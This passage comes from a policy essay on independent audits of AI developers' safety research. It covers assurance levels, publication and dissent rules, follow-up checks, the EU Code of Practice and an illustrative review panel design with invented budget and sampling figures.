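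Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based on how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. They place the best current AI assessments at the first level and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. Auditors at the second level would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. At the fourth level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

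They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. As with Grossman's boxes of apples, this works only if the panel knows the evidence exists, so a panel should first ask for a complete list of studies. Someone independent must also judge the company's reasons. Otherwise, a company that withholds instructions for making a weapon will look as guilty as one hiding a failed safety test.

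### Publication and dissent

Sponsors of a National Academies report cannot see it until anonymous outside experts have reviewed it and it is final, according to the Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*. This stops a sponsor from pressing the authors to soften a draft. The same rule would be risky in a review of an AI developer, because the panel relies on unpublished material that few outsiders could check for mistakes.

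Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and put its objections on record. The company's board, its senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. These terms are better than a veto, but the company would still write the version that most people read. A fair summary can still leave out the details another expert would need to find a mistake, so the panel should write the public version.

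OMB requires a panel's report either to print every reviewer's comments in full or to present the group's view together with any disagreements. The report must also name the reviewers, but it does not have to attribute each comment. This lets a junior researcher criticise a powerful colleague's work without putting her name to the criticism, although people may guess who made it if the panel has only five members.

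The UN's AI panel did less to record disagreement. According to Tucker and colleagues, its report presented a broad consensus among 40 experts and added only that "no member endorses every point". Readers could not tell which points were in dispute. Recording dissent makes a report longer and gives the institution something to quote against unwelcome findings, but the results from the mock grant panels are a good reason to record what members thought before they met.

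### Who checks the follow-up

For the most important reviews, OMB requires the agency to publish a written response saying where it agrees or disagrees, what it has done or will do, and why that deals with the reviewers' main concerns. The Dutch position document serves a similar purpose. In both systems the reviewed organisation or its board reports on the follow-up, and OMB's bulletin gives nobody a right to sue an agency that ignores it.

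Bringing back a few of the original reviewers after a year would be a stronger check and would cost little. They would know what they had meant by a recommendation and could tell whether the institution had met it or only reworded a policy. But they may be too attached to their own recommendations, so at least one new member should join them.

Brundage and colleagues want another body to check the auditors. They would base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version could have a second auditor repeat some audits and could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the developer changes something important, such as the model or its safeguards. These measures would require many more qualified people than the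 field has now, and probably new laws.

### Which of these rules bind AI developers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release. Brundage and colleagues point out that this requirement applies only as far as a developer can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Developers that sign the Code and comply with it are legally presumed to be following the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

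The Code also requires developers to give assessors "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think best practice currently amounts to the lowest of their access levels, which offers little beyond questions and answers. A developer might therefore meet the Code while showing an assessor little about how it does its safety research.

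The White House Accord and the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations are also voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose whether to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report.

Governments could also make audits a condition of buying AI for hospitals or the armed forces, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. That would be easier than regulating the whole industry, but it would not affect developers that sell nothing to the government. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little emphasis on selling products.

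### An illustration: reviewing one developer's safety research

The following design is an illustration with invented numbers, and no developer has agreed to it. It assumes a developer with 150 safety researchers who have started 400 studies in the past two years.

**Members.** An independent non-profit appoints seven people: three AI safety researchers, a machine-learning academic, two safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power, and a statistician from medicine, where researchers have long worried about unpublished trials. The developer can object to candidates but cannot nominate them. Members own no shares in any AI developer, have not worked for the developer under review in the past two years, and agree not to join it for a year after serving. At most two members come from organisations that need the developer's models for their own work. Former employees can give interviews but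 do not score anything.

**Budget.** Members work 30 days each at $1,500 a day, for a total of $315,000. A secretary and three engineers cost $500,000, and computing, travel and secure equipment cost another $500,000. The whole review costs about $1.3 million. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, a company with $19 billion in capital spending would pay $9.5 million a year into the common fund, so one review would use about a seventh of that. The developer pays before the review begins and cannot get the money back if it dislikes the report.

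**Access.** The developer gives the panel a list of all 400 studies, including failed and abandoned ones. It picks ten to show its best work, and the panel draws 30 others at random. If the developer dropped 40 studies because the results were unwelcome, the random draw has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. The engineers rerun five of the 30 and check the full list against records of computer use for missing studies.

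The panel also interviews 40 randomly chosen researchers without their managers present. If eight of the 150 know about a serious problem and would mention it, 40 interviews have a 92 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with 43 per cent for ten. The developer promises in writing not to punish anyone for what they tell the panel, and the non-profit takes complaints if the developer breaks that promise.

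| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The non-profit publishes the candidates' interests, hears objections and appoints the panel |
| 3 | The developer supplies a 20-page self-assessment and the list of studies |
| 4 | Members read the evidence and record their scores alone |
| 5 | The panel spends two weeks on site while the engineers rerun studies |
| 6 | The panel meets in private and drafts its report |
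| 7 | The developer corrects facts and requests redactions |
| 8 | The non-profit publishes the report |
| 10 | The developer publishes its response |
| 20 | Two members and one newcomer return to check what has changed |

**Publication.** Everyone involved agrees on a publication date before the panel sees any evidence. The developer can ask to redact only trade secrets, customers' private data, and details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. An arbitrator with access to the full text settles disputes within two weeks. The panel writes the public version, which explains how each redaction affects the panel's conclusions and includes any remaining disagreements and the members' first scores without names. The developer's board receives the full report.

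This design would not compel the developer to take part, but the developer could not withdraw in secret, as companies could in METR's early 2026 pilot. If it withdrew after the panel was appointed, the non-profit would announce the withdrawal and say which evidence the panel had already seen.
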